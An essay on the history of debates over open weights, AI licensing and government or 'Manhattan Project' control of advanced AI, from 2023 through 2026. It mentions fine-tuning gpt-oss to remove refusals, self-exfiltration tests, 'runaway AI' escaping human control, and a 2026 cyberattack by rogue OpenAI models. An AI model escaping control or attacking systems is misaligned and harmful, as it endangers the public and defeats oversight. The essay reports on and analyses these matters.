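Sutskever repeated the point at Stanford in April. In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), the interviewer asks him whether safety or money drove OpenAI to close its models. He answers that capabilities are not yet high enough for safety to be the reason and that AI is "in the competitive phase." His example of a system too powerful to release is one that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, renting the space and hiring the technicians. He also grants that openness has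 the benefit of keeping power from concentrating in the few companies that build AI.

Vincent raised a possible motive that the GPT-4 report does not mention, which was avoiding lawsuits. Artists and the photo agency Getty Images were suing makers of image generators for training on their work, and disclosing training data helps potential plaintiffs find grounds to sue. Sutskever said that training data is technology, and that OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason as its parameter count. He did not reply when asked whether the company could rule out pirated material. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI objected to the secrecy on practical grounds. He said he would not trust a self-driving car trained without snow, and that nobody could tell what similar gaps GPT-4's training might have.

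### From one company's choice to a rule for everyone

A company can protect its market position by keeping its own secrets, but that doesn't prevent misuse if a rival publishes an equally capable model, as the Brown students had shown on a small scale. Anyone who takes Sutskever's safety argument seriously therefore ends up wanting a rule that binds other developers too. Whether to impose such a rule became a more pressing question when someone leaked LLaMA, a language model from Facebook's owner Meta, a few weeks before GPT-4 appeared. President Biden's order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights and to recommend a policy.

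That same month, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, organized a reply, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. Eventually 1,821 people signed it, including Gokaslan. The signatories accepted that people could abuse open models but said the same was true of proprietary ones. They called the idea that tight proprietary control was the only protection "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and argued that hasty regulation could concentrate power and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. Some of them had a commercial interest in saying so, including people from Meta, the French lab Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, but many others did not, such as the security expert Bruce Schneier and the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa.

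The statement's argument about concentration of power is stronger than its argument about misuse, because scrutiny helps a developer fix a model it still controls but not copies that other people have already downloaded. The signatories also said they disagreed among themselves about how developers should release open models.

The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, answered Biden's request in July 2024 after receiving 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) assesses marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. The agency found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being, but monitor the risks and remain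 able to impose restrictions later.

This was a provisional defeat for the proposed rule. NTIA conceded that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had built or released the dangerous model. Waiting for proof is sensible when a maker can recall its product, but it is much riskier with a released model, which nobody can recall.

States could still regulate AI on their own, and in August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most capable models. Mozilla (2024) feared the bill would seriously harm open-source development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

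### OpenAI returns to open weights

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that it said performed about as well as OpenAI's at a fraction of the cost. Days later Altman told Reddit users that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. According to VentureBeat, he added that not everyone at the company agreed. Less than two years earlier, Sutskever had said that OpenAI had been wrong to be open.

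On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download and change. It first tested what an attacker might do with the larger model, a kind of test it had not described for GPT-2. According to *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI's staff trained versions of the model on biology and cybersecurity data and removed its tendency to refuse. Even these versions did not reach the level that the company's safety rules class as high capability. Three outside expert groups reviewed the method.

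In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel found the approach sensible but objected that OpenAI itself had set the standard and judged the result. Hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed soon appeared. DeepSeek and Alibaba then released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, interpreted the release as a strategic response to open-source competition, although OpenAI described it as serving users. OpenAI kept the training data and methods behind its best models secret. The analyst Dylan Patel observed that the company had built the open models only from publicly known components, so it released a useful product without giving up its advantage.

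The dispute returned in July 2026, after the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released a strong open model called Kimi K3 and the Trump administration considered restrictions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter opposing "premature restrictions". OpenAI later signed it, but Anthropic did not. According to a *New York Times* report summarized in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, OpenAI and Anthropic were meanwhile lobbying privately to restrict Chinese open models, which were undercutting them on price. Before the letter appeared, Brockman had said he had taken no part in talks with the administration about a ban. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*, Amodei says Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weight models" and calls harmless ones a public good. He wanted tighter controls on chips and a ban on industrial-scale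 distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one.

Advocates of openness had gained a good example that month. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, told CNBC that his company had tried to use Anthropic's Fable 5 to analyze a cyberattack by rogue OpenAI models. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* reports that Fable's safeguards could not distinguish the company from an attacker, so Hugging Face contained the attack with an open Chinese model.

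### Misuse, theft and market position

A lab's secrecy can protect the public from misuse, the lab's property from theft, or its market position from competitors, and each aim calls for somewhat different measures. Withholding the weights matters most for preventing misuse. Preventing theft requires security as well as secrecy. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered access through a hosted service. A lab worried about competitors will also hide its data and methods, because competitors would copy them.

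In practice, a decision to withhold something usually serves several of these purposes. A model's weights are dangerous if misused, and they are also the company's product. A training method would help a hostile state as much as a commercial rival. Labs regard distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers, as theft when it is done to their models, while many of those who do it consider it ordinary engineering. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* says the leading labs keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation.

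Outsiders therefore cannot infer a company's motive from its secrecy. OpenAI could have left the same details out of the GPT-4 report if it had worried only about terrorists or only about competition from Google. The evidence that competition was the main reason in 2023 is that Sutskever said so. What a company releases is slightly better evidence of its motive than what it withholds. With gpt-oss, OpenAI released the weights, which matter most for misuse, and withheld the methods, which matter most to competitors. That fits a commercial motive, but it also fits Sutskever's view that only weak models are fine to release.

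To settle whether the danger justifies secrecy, someone independent would have to see what the company withholds. Jess Whittlestone, who led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details of GPT-4. But she told Vincent that such decisions "shouldn't be up to individual companies" and that independent third parties should help decide whether a model is fit to release.

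## The 2023 campaign for licensing, and the first prominent call to nationalize AI

In March 2023, no American agency was responsible for deciding whether an AI model was fit to release. On May 16, Altman asked Congress to create one when he testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies but distrusted large ones.

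### Altman's licensing agency

Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day." Altman proposed three measures, according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023). A new agency would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. Safety standards would include tests that a model had to pass before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would audit the models, so that nobody had to rely on the word of the company or the agency.

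In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked more cautiously for "licensing or registration requirements." Registration alone would not have let the government refuse permission. Both versions covered development as well as release, so a strict agency could have stopped a model before anyone trained it.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked which systems the law should cover. Altman said the easiest threshold to set was the amount of computing used in training, but he preferred one based on capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted start-ups, individual researchers and open-source models to fall below the threshold. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the license was meant for systems on the way to AGI and not for "what these models are capable of today," so OpenAI's best product, GPT-4, might not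 have needed one.

The senators heard little about why such systems might be dangerous. Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman a sentence he had written in 2015 about the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman replied by discussing jobs. Marcus then pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what was. Altman answered, without mentioning extinction, that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he said could happen in many ways.

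The senators made the nuclear comparison largely on their own. Josh Hawley wondered whether AI would be like the printing press or the atom bomb. Lindsey Graham said that nuclear power plants need a license from a commission, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said OpenAI had been calling for that. Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them." According to the law firm Pillsbury, Durbin, Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker all supported a new federal agency.

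Montgomery did not. IBM wanted the government to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest, and to rely on existing agencies. Unlike Altman, Marcus wanted an agency that could also recall a product after release.

Altman also made an argument against secret development that applies to both companies and states. He told Senator Christopher Coons that building a very powerful system in secret and then "dropping it on the world all at once" would not go well, and that OpenAI released its models while they were still weak so that people could get used to them. But by release he meant public access to a product. In his written statement, he said that OpenAI offers its most powerful models as services partly to protect its intellectual property, and keeps the weights within OpenAI and its partner Microsoft.

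### An inspectorate for superintelligence

Six days after the hearing, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that within ten years AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They argued that the possible existential risk meant the world could not merely react to events.

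They proposed an international authority similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. It would oversee any AI effort above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test systems against safety standards, limit how widely developers deployed them, and set security requirements. Companies could first adopt parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law. Models below the threshold would need no licenses or audits, and each country would decide what an AI may say.

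This would be a stronger body than the IAEA, which can inspect and report but cannot order a country to shut a reactor. Even the IAEA depends on its members' consent. As Quartz pointed out, North Korea joined in 1974, later expelled the inspectors and left in 1994. A government determined to build superintelligence could do the same. OpenAI hoped that tracking computing and energy use would make the plan enforceable, and Altman had told the Senate that the United States could use its influence over chips to set international standards. This approach works only while chips remain scarce and the countries that control them agree.

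The post also mentioned a more drastic way to coordinate the leading developers, in which major governments would set up a project that many existing efforts would join. Alternatively, everyone could agree to limit how much AI capability grew each year. The idea of a government project was not new to OpenAI, since Brockman had put "Government project" on the company's timeline in 2017. The post presented it as one option among several, and the three founders did not say who would own the result or ask any government to take over a company. They said that stopping superintelligence altogether would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

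Outsiders could adapt Altman's proposal to their own plans. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* cited his support for "safety tiers" enforced by an agency like those that oversee atomic energy, but argued that the United States should first build such a system at home. Under its plan, participating companies would receive clearance to work on projects in a "Red" category, and every AI company under American jurisdiction would have to follow rules on disclosing its riskier research.

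### The extinction statement

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world. No leader from Meta signed the statement.

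The statement was the strongest warning of the summer, but it included no demand for government power. That probably helped it attract so many names, because people who disagreed about licensing could all sign it. Its comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war also point toward very different policies. Governments fight pandemics mainly with public health agencies, vaccines and monitoring, whereas they limit the risk of nuclear war through treaties and state control of the weapons. People who wanted more control than the signatories did could still quote them. Others suspected a commercial motive, and the Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

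### "Frontier AI Regulation"

In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) explained in detail how licensing might work. Its 24 listed authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and policy researchers such as Whittlestone. According to a note in the paper, the listed authors and their employers do not necessarily agree with everything in it.

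The paper gives three reasons for regulating the most capable models before anyone uses them. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly as models grow, and users often discover more of them after release. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse, because people keep finding ways around the safeguards. Models also spread quickly, as LLaMA did when it leaked within about a week of its announcement. If these claims are right, IBM's approach of regulating particular uses starts too late, because a criminal with a copy of the weights would ignore rules for hospitals or banks.

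Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments and outside experts to develop safety standards first. Regulators could then get the information they needed through mandatory disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers. To enforce the standards, a supervisory authority could publicly name violators, fine them or bar them from the market. The most demanding option was to require a license to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. To get a development license, a company might have to protect its models against theft and assess the risks before each new training run. Anderljung and colleagues also said that if a model posed severe risks that its developer could not reduce, the developer should not deploy it and should consider deleting it.

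The proposal supported licensing only for the riskiest work, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other methods looked inadequate. It said that licensing the AI of 2023 could be an excessive burden. It also acknowledged that its definition of a frontier model was too vague for a law, partly because regulators would have to judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rules applied to it.

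They also dealt with secrecy. Regulators would have to protect what companies told them by limiting who could see it and setting clear rules on classification. Anderljung and colleagues called open-source AI an important public good, but thought developers might have to hold back the most dangerous models until they could release them safely, much as security researchers keep quiet about a software flaw until the maker has fixed it. The comparison is imperfect because a software company can usually fix a flaw in weeks, while nobody knew how to make a released model permanently safe.

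The paper also contains some of the best objections to its own proposal. Licensing could concentrate power in the companies that held licenses. Politicians or authoritarian governments could abuse the power to block models. Regulators would depend on the companies for expertise, which could lead to regulatory capture. It suggests subsidies for small developers, independent experts, and waiting periods before regulators could take jobs with the companies they had overseen. These precautions are sensible, but they make the scheme harder to build, and it already required skills that few governments had.

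None of these four documents proposed public ownership. Altman and *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed treating AI companies somewhat like drug makers or banks, which need the state's permission for what they do but keep their profits. OpenAI's possible joint project came closest to a state takeover, but OpenAI suggested it only in passing.

### Charles Jennings and the "Humane AI Commission"

In August 2023 Charles Jennings, a former chief executive of an AI company, published an essay in *Politico* calling on the United States to "nationalize key parts of AI." Portside, a left-wing site, reposted it as *There's Only One Way To Control AI*. The essay seems to have been the first prominent call to nationalize AI, although other writers were already proposing strong state powers. The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, for example, recommended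 emergency presidential powers over AI companies, short of nationalization.

Jennings begins with a story from 2014, when his laboratory was training NeuralEye, a program first developed for the Mars rover, to match different photographs of the same face. His colleague Andrej Szenasy gave it a picture of his eight-year-old son, whose face was not in its collection of 14,000. NeuralEye ranked Szenasy's own face as the third closest match, though Jennings could see no resemblance between father and son. The engineer who had written the algorithm could not explain the result. Jennings concludes that nobody, including the builders, fully understands these systems.

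The father would have ranked in the top three by chance about once in 4,700 tries, so the program may well have detected a real likeness. But it is not strange for a face-matching program to find a family resemblance. The engineer could not explain the output, but that does not show that he could not control the machine.

Jennings then argues that surprises of this sort raise the possibility of "runaway AI", which moves beyond human control and disrupts power, food, water, financial markets or public health. He gives this step too little support. A program can be hard to explain and still do nothing until someone runs it, so Jennings also has to assume that AI will act on its own, pursue goals its makers did not intend, and have access to important systems. Altman had at least sketched such an argument in 2015, when he wrote about programs that use up resources people need.

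Jennings then rejects the alternatives. He says the pause that hundreds of experts had requested in an open letter that spring would mainly benefit China, and he fears a world where President Xi Jinping controls AI even more than one with runaway AI. He compares leaving AI to the market to President Truman handing nuclear bombs to Westinghouse, the electrical company. He also thinks laws change too slowly for ordinary regulation to keep up. When he advised on AI policy at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, he found that members of Congress confused AI with social media or asked why they couldn't just unplug it. Disclosure would not help much either, he argues, because he could see every part of NeuralEye and still did not know how it had matched the boy to his father.

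Jennings supports some ordinary measures, including export controls, labels for deepfakes and new reporting duties. But he opposes complex approval schemes modelled on those of the Food and Drug Administration, which large technology companies often favored, because such schemes would make it much harder for small companies to use AI. Altman had asked the Senate for something close to these schemes. Jennings offers nationalization as an alternative to the companies' campaign, and he argues for it mostly from his own career. He mentions experts' warnings about runaway AI, but only as background.

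That leaves what Jennings calls the Truman option. Within 100 days of the next inauguration, the president would announce a national emergency plan, and a new "Humane AI Commission", run by a diverse group of experts and as apolitical as possible, would take control of the most advanced models. Jennings compares these models to nuclear reactors. *Politico*'s subheading says that AI "requires federal ownership", but Jennings writes mostly of control and cites President Roosevelt's temporary takeovers of factories in the Second World War. He does not say whether the government would buy the models, what it would pay, or whether the companies would keep running them.

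Jennings also argues that the public has a stake in AI because taxpayers funded seven decades of the research on which the companies built their fortunes. Even if AI were perfectly safe, this would be a reason for the public to share in the profits, though not by itself a reason for the government to run the laboratories.

Jennings's argument from danger doesn't show that government control would be safer. If nobody understands these systems, government experts won't either, and a machine that escapes human control is no safer if the state owns it. Jennings could reply that a public body would be more willing than a company to slow down, since it has no shareholders. But he also wants the plan to secure American leadership in AI for generations, which gives the commission its own reason to hurry. His legal route is also doubtful. Congress created Truman's Atomic Energy Commission by statute,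 and when Truman seized the steel mills on his own authority in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against him.

Critics attacked the precedent of the Atomic Energy Commission. In a reply summarized by OODA Loop, one critic argued that the commission put weapons ahead of civilian electricity and held back an industry that might have made power almost free. The claim about weapons is more persuasive than the claim about almost free power, because it is hard to know what nuclear power would have cost under other management. The weapons claim also suggests a problem for Jennings, since the armed forces might become the most important customer of a commission created to make AI humane.

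Alexander Hartley later connected the companies' warnings to public ownership much more directly than Jennings had. In a *Boston Review* essay quoted in *To Whom Does the World Belong?* (Tanglao, 2024), he asks whether private companies should hold patents on AI at all if it is as dangerous and powerful as "its developers claim", and he cites Jennings's comparison with Truman's commission. Hartley does not have to prove that AI is dangerous, because his argument relies on the companies' own description of it.

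### Hogarth's secure facility

Ian Hogarth had made a proposal four months before Jennings that was in some ways more radical. Hogarth (2023), in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, wrote as an investor in more than 50 AI start-ups who was worried by what he had seen. He imagined confining the most dangerous research to an "island", a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. Trying to build such systems anywhere else would be illegal, and companies could sell the results only once researchers had proved them safe. He cited CERN as a precedent, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments set up together. A column on Today in the Markets adds that he wanted legislators to question the heads of the AI laboratories under oath.

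Both men wanted public institutions to take the most advanced work away from private companies, but Jennings wanted the United States to win the race, while Hogarth wanted governments to end it by doing the work together. Hogarth's approach makes better sense if the AI itself is the main danger, but it is much harder to arrange, because China and the United States would have to trust the same facility and close their own. Miotti (2023) and two co-authors developed a similar plan that October for a single international facility with a monopoly on advanced AI.

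Hogarth's plan would let the companies keep their existing products, so it is not nationalization in the usual sense. But a company whose value depends on its next model might prefer being bought out to being banned from building it. In June 2023 the British government made Hogarth chair of its new AI taskforce, but it did not build the island he had proposed.

### Voluntary promises and Executive Order 14110

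The US government chose much weaker measures. On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased weights from theft, and to report publicly what their systems could and could not do. The commitments resembled the voluntary first step OpenAI had suggested in May, and they gave the government no new power to punish a company that broke them.

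President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, made some of the reporting compulsory. Developers of the largest models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their red-teaming results, who held the model weights, and how the weights were protected. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and capacity. The main reporting threshold for models was 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anderljung and colleagues had mentioned the 10^26 figure in a footnote, as an amount that probably exceeded the training of any model so far. The match shows how close the two efforts were, though it does not prove that officials took the number from the paper.

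Under the order, a developer could report that its model had failed a safety test and release it anyway. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. By then, Congress had still not created the agency Altman had asked for.

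## "Situational Awareness" and the proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project, 2024 to 2025

Altman's licensing agency would have left private companies to build AGI. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued that a private company should not be in charge of it. In *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, he predicted that the US government would have its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 (Aschenbrenner, 2024). In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he dismissed plans for licensing and safety standards as well-intentioned but a "category error". He compared leaving superintelligence to a start-up to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

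Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. After a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system that year, Aschenbrenner wrote a memo telling the board that the company's security was too weak to stop spies from China and elsewhere. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said the "leak" was a harmless brainstorming document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He also said OpenAI had told him the memo was a major reason for his firing. OpenAI denied that the memo had contributed to the decision.

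The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* says Aschenbrenner launched a fund for AGI investments alongside the essays. Other accounts put the launch slightly later, but Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called him the founder of such a firm on June 23. The fund managed about $45 billion at its peak in July 2026. It lost about $35 billion that month because it had invested with borrowed money and AI infrastructure stocks fell sharply. It had to sell all its publicly traded shares. When Aschenbrenner predicted that Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and electricity, he was running, or was about to run, a fund that would gain from such spending. This gave him a financial interest in the prediction, but it doesn't make the prediction wrong, and someone who sincerely expected a boom would naturally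 invest in it.

### From trend lines to "The Project"

The argument of *Situational Awareness* has five steps:

1. AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". The computing power used to train the best models grows about threefold a year, and better algorithms bring a similar gain, so the effective total grows about tenfold a year. Turning chatbots into agents that can carry out tasks adds more. Progress of this kind took OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a smart high-school student (GPT-4) in four years, and a second jump of the same size should follow by 2027.
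2. Superintelligence will come soon after AGI. Hundreds of millions of AI researchers, all of them copies of an AGI, could fit ten years of progress in algorithms into one year or less.
3. Superintelligence will decide the military balance. A lead of a few months could settle a war, and by the early 2030s the entire American arsenal will probably be obsolete.
4. The labs cannot keep their secrets from China. They treat security as an afterthought, so Chinese spies can take their methods now and the weights of a superintelligence later.
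5. The US government will therefore take control of the work through a national effort, which Aschenbrenner calls "The Project", and it should.

The claims about AGI, superintelligence and military power are forecasts. The claim about security concerned the labs in 2024, and Aschenbrenner had worked at one of them. His conclusion is both a forecast and a recommendation, although he plays down the recommendation. He calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that he is predicting a government project whether or not anyone likes it. But he also calls The Project "the only sane" option and argues that, if it is coming anyway, starting early would be better than starting late.

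The conclusion depends heavily on the sudden leap from AGI to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner concedes that ordinary regulation might be appropriate if AI developed more slowly, and a few months' lead would also matter much less in that case. Whether the leap happens depends on how much millions of automated researchers could achieve with a limited supply of chips for their experiments.

Aschenbrenner thinks only the intelligence agencies could keep China from stealing the weights, and that this alone would make a government project necessary. Researchers would have to accept strict vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. He also thinks a chief executive in control of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He writes that the labs' own arrangements for preventing this "collapsed the first time they were tested", apparently referring to OpenAI's board,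 which fired Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. He argues that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have a much longer record of restraining power.

Aschenbrenner's safety argument for putting the state in command draws on the companies' warnings. He notes that some labs acknowledge their work could cause a catastrophe and promise to do whatever is necessary when the time comes. He doubts that anyone should stake the lives of every American on that promise, since commercial competition could push all the labs to race ahead. Altman had cited the same danger to argue for licenses.

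Aschenbrenner expected the government to deal with the labs roughly as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture between the government, the labs and the big cloud-computing companies, so the Project would not necessarily mean nationalization. He wrote that the labs would "voluntarily" agree to merge, as they had "voluntarily" made promises to the White House in 2023, putting the word in quotation marks both times. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would pay for the Project and oversee it, and he suggested that the Senate confirm its leaders, because most of Congress and even the vice president had known nothing about the original Manhattan Project. Once the danger had passed, companies could develop civilian products, as Boeing did when it turned its work on bombers into the 707 airliner.

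Aschenbrenner also wanted democracies to build superintelligence together, in an alliance modelled on the secret wartime agreement between Britain and the United States on the atomic bomb. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted safety rules. The United States would enforce this "if necessary". Under his plan, one group of countries would keep the technology and stop the others from building it, whereas OpenAI's proposed international authority would have inspected every major developer.

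Aschenbrenner supported his prediction with the story of Szilard's early warnings about the bomb. He expected officials to be late again, as they had been in 1940 and with Covid in early 2020, and then to do too much at once. These precedents show that governments can change course quickly once they are frightened. They are weaker evidence that governments will take over a technology that already earns private companies billions of dollars, which uranium fission did not in 1940.

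### The forecasts in December 2026

Aschenbrenner's forecasts of AI capabilities have held up well. He expected models to outperform people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026, and by December 2026 models had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He expected AI agents to start automating software engineering widely by 2027 or 2028, and AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs. He also predicted a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself. In 2026, Hugging Face had to contain an attack by rogue OpenAI models that was close to what he described. His date for AGI is still a year away, and whether he is right will depend partly on how AGI is defined.

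He was less accurate about the competition. In a footnote, he predicted that open-weight models would lag a couple of years behind the best ones. By December 2026, the best open models were Chinese and only months behind. This matters for the argument about theft because better security would not stop Chinese labs from making progress of their own and would do little about distillation.

It is too early to judge his forecast about the government. He expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027 and The Project to begin between late 2026 and 2028. He expected the rapid automation of AI research to be under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence to exist by 2030. In December 2026 the labs were still competing private companies, though officials had restricted access to an Anthropic model mid-year.

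### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a similar-sounding proposal. Congress created the twelve-member advisory commission in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) makes 32 recommendations. The first of the ten that the commissioners considered most important is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners approved the report, though they voted on it as a whole.

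The Commission asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, with money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also asked for the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to items that the AI industry needs. DX is the highest level in a priority system based on the Defense Production Act, and suppliers must fill DX orders before all others. According to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*, the Commission offered no specific funding plan, and OpenAI was also asking for more government investment at the time.

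These powers would have made the government a very large customer with first claim on supplies. The Commission did not ask the government to own the labs, license them, merge them or stop them from training models on their own. Aschenbrenner had argued that a state project would be better at deciding when to slow down. The Commission kept the idea of a race and the comparison with the atomic bomb, but left out the problem of control. Its recommendation contains no safety test and does not suggest that AGI might be dangerous to the country that built it.

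*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's full 2024 report, contains the evidence. Its AI section, about 26 pages long, covers chips, computing power, models, data and military uses. Most of the findings favor the United States. Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. Engineers and industry insiders put Chinese generative AI at least a year behind, and the chairman of Alibaba said two years, although some analysts thought the best Chinese models had roughly caught up with GPT-4. Chinese companies relied heavily on American open models, and censorship rules made their own models harder to develop.

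The section also documents serious Chinese ambitions in AI. It describes the government's 2017 plan for leadership in the field and the military's purchases of AI for drones and surveillance. In a sample of almost 2,000 military contracts from 2020, 119 appeared to be directly related to AI. But the section does not describe a Chinese attempt to build AGI, or use the term at all. It does not quote any AI company's warning about AGI or superintelligence, so the Commission did not rest its case on the labs' warnings. Its text does not mention Aschenbrenner either.

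On the day the report appeared, the journalist Garrison Lovely noted in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that one of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", yet the report mentioned AGI only where it recommended an American race. Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, did not answer Lovely's request for comment. Lovely read China's 2017 plan as a program of ordinary industrial growth, since its 2030 target for the size of the AI industry was only a little above what market analysts already expected. He compared the claim of a Chinese race to AGI to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles.

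Lovely also found mistakes that suggest the Commission did not know the subject well. The Commission referred to a nonexistent product called "ChatGPT-3" and described OpenAI as a model. It defined AGI both as matching human abilities and as surpassing "the sharpest human minds at every task", so Congress would have had no way to tell when the program had succeeded.

He acknowledged that China might be racing after all. The Commission could also have argued that the United States should get AGI first whatever China was doing. It would then have needed evidence that AGI was within reach and that a government program would get there sooner than the companies, but the section on AI contains no evidence for either claim. The Commission recommended an American "AGI Manhattan Project" seven years after Altman told intelligence officials about a Chinese one, but it did not show that the Chinese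 project existed.

The proposal suited the politics of the time. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners that February, reported that both parties wanted to outcompete China and that Congress and the Trump administration had little interest in regulating AI. A program of contracts and priority orders would help the companies without imposing new rules on them.

Hastings-Woodhouse asked what would make such a project less dangerous, without endorsing the recommendation. She proposed a board of technical experts with legal power to block the training of a new model, and risk thresholds beyond which work would have to stop. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause, and they would have a protected way to dissent. Urgent warnings would travel through a channel like the one American intelligence agencies set up in 1959, which cut the time for critical news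 to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Above all, the project's leaders would have to be willing to give up the race if they found they could not control what they were building. It is hard to see how a program "dedicated to racing" could keep that option open.

### Gladstone AI's plan

In April 2025 Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that studies AI and national security, published a much more detailed study, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris 2025). The study credited Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream and cited the Commission's recommendation as a sign of growing support. The Harrises spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including researchers and executives at the leading labs, intelligence professionals, former government hackers, constitutional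 lawyers and builders of data centers. They also toured data centers with former special forces soldiers, who assessed how well the sites were protected.

Harris and Harris concluded that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every U.S. frontier lab. During an earlier investigation, lab employees had told them that foreign governments were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. Employees also said that executives at some top labs had silenced staff who asked for better security. One researcher described a running joke that his lab was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything it did. A former researcher said that labs were trying to crack down on employees they suspected of talking to the government. Harris and Harris thought that most labs had since improved, but not nearly enough.

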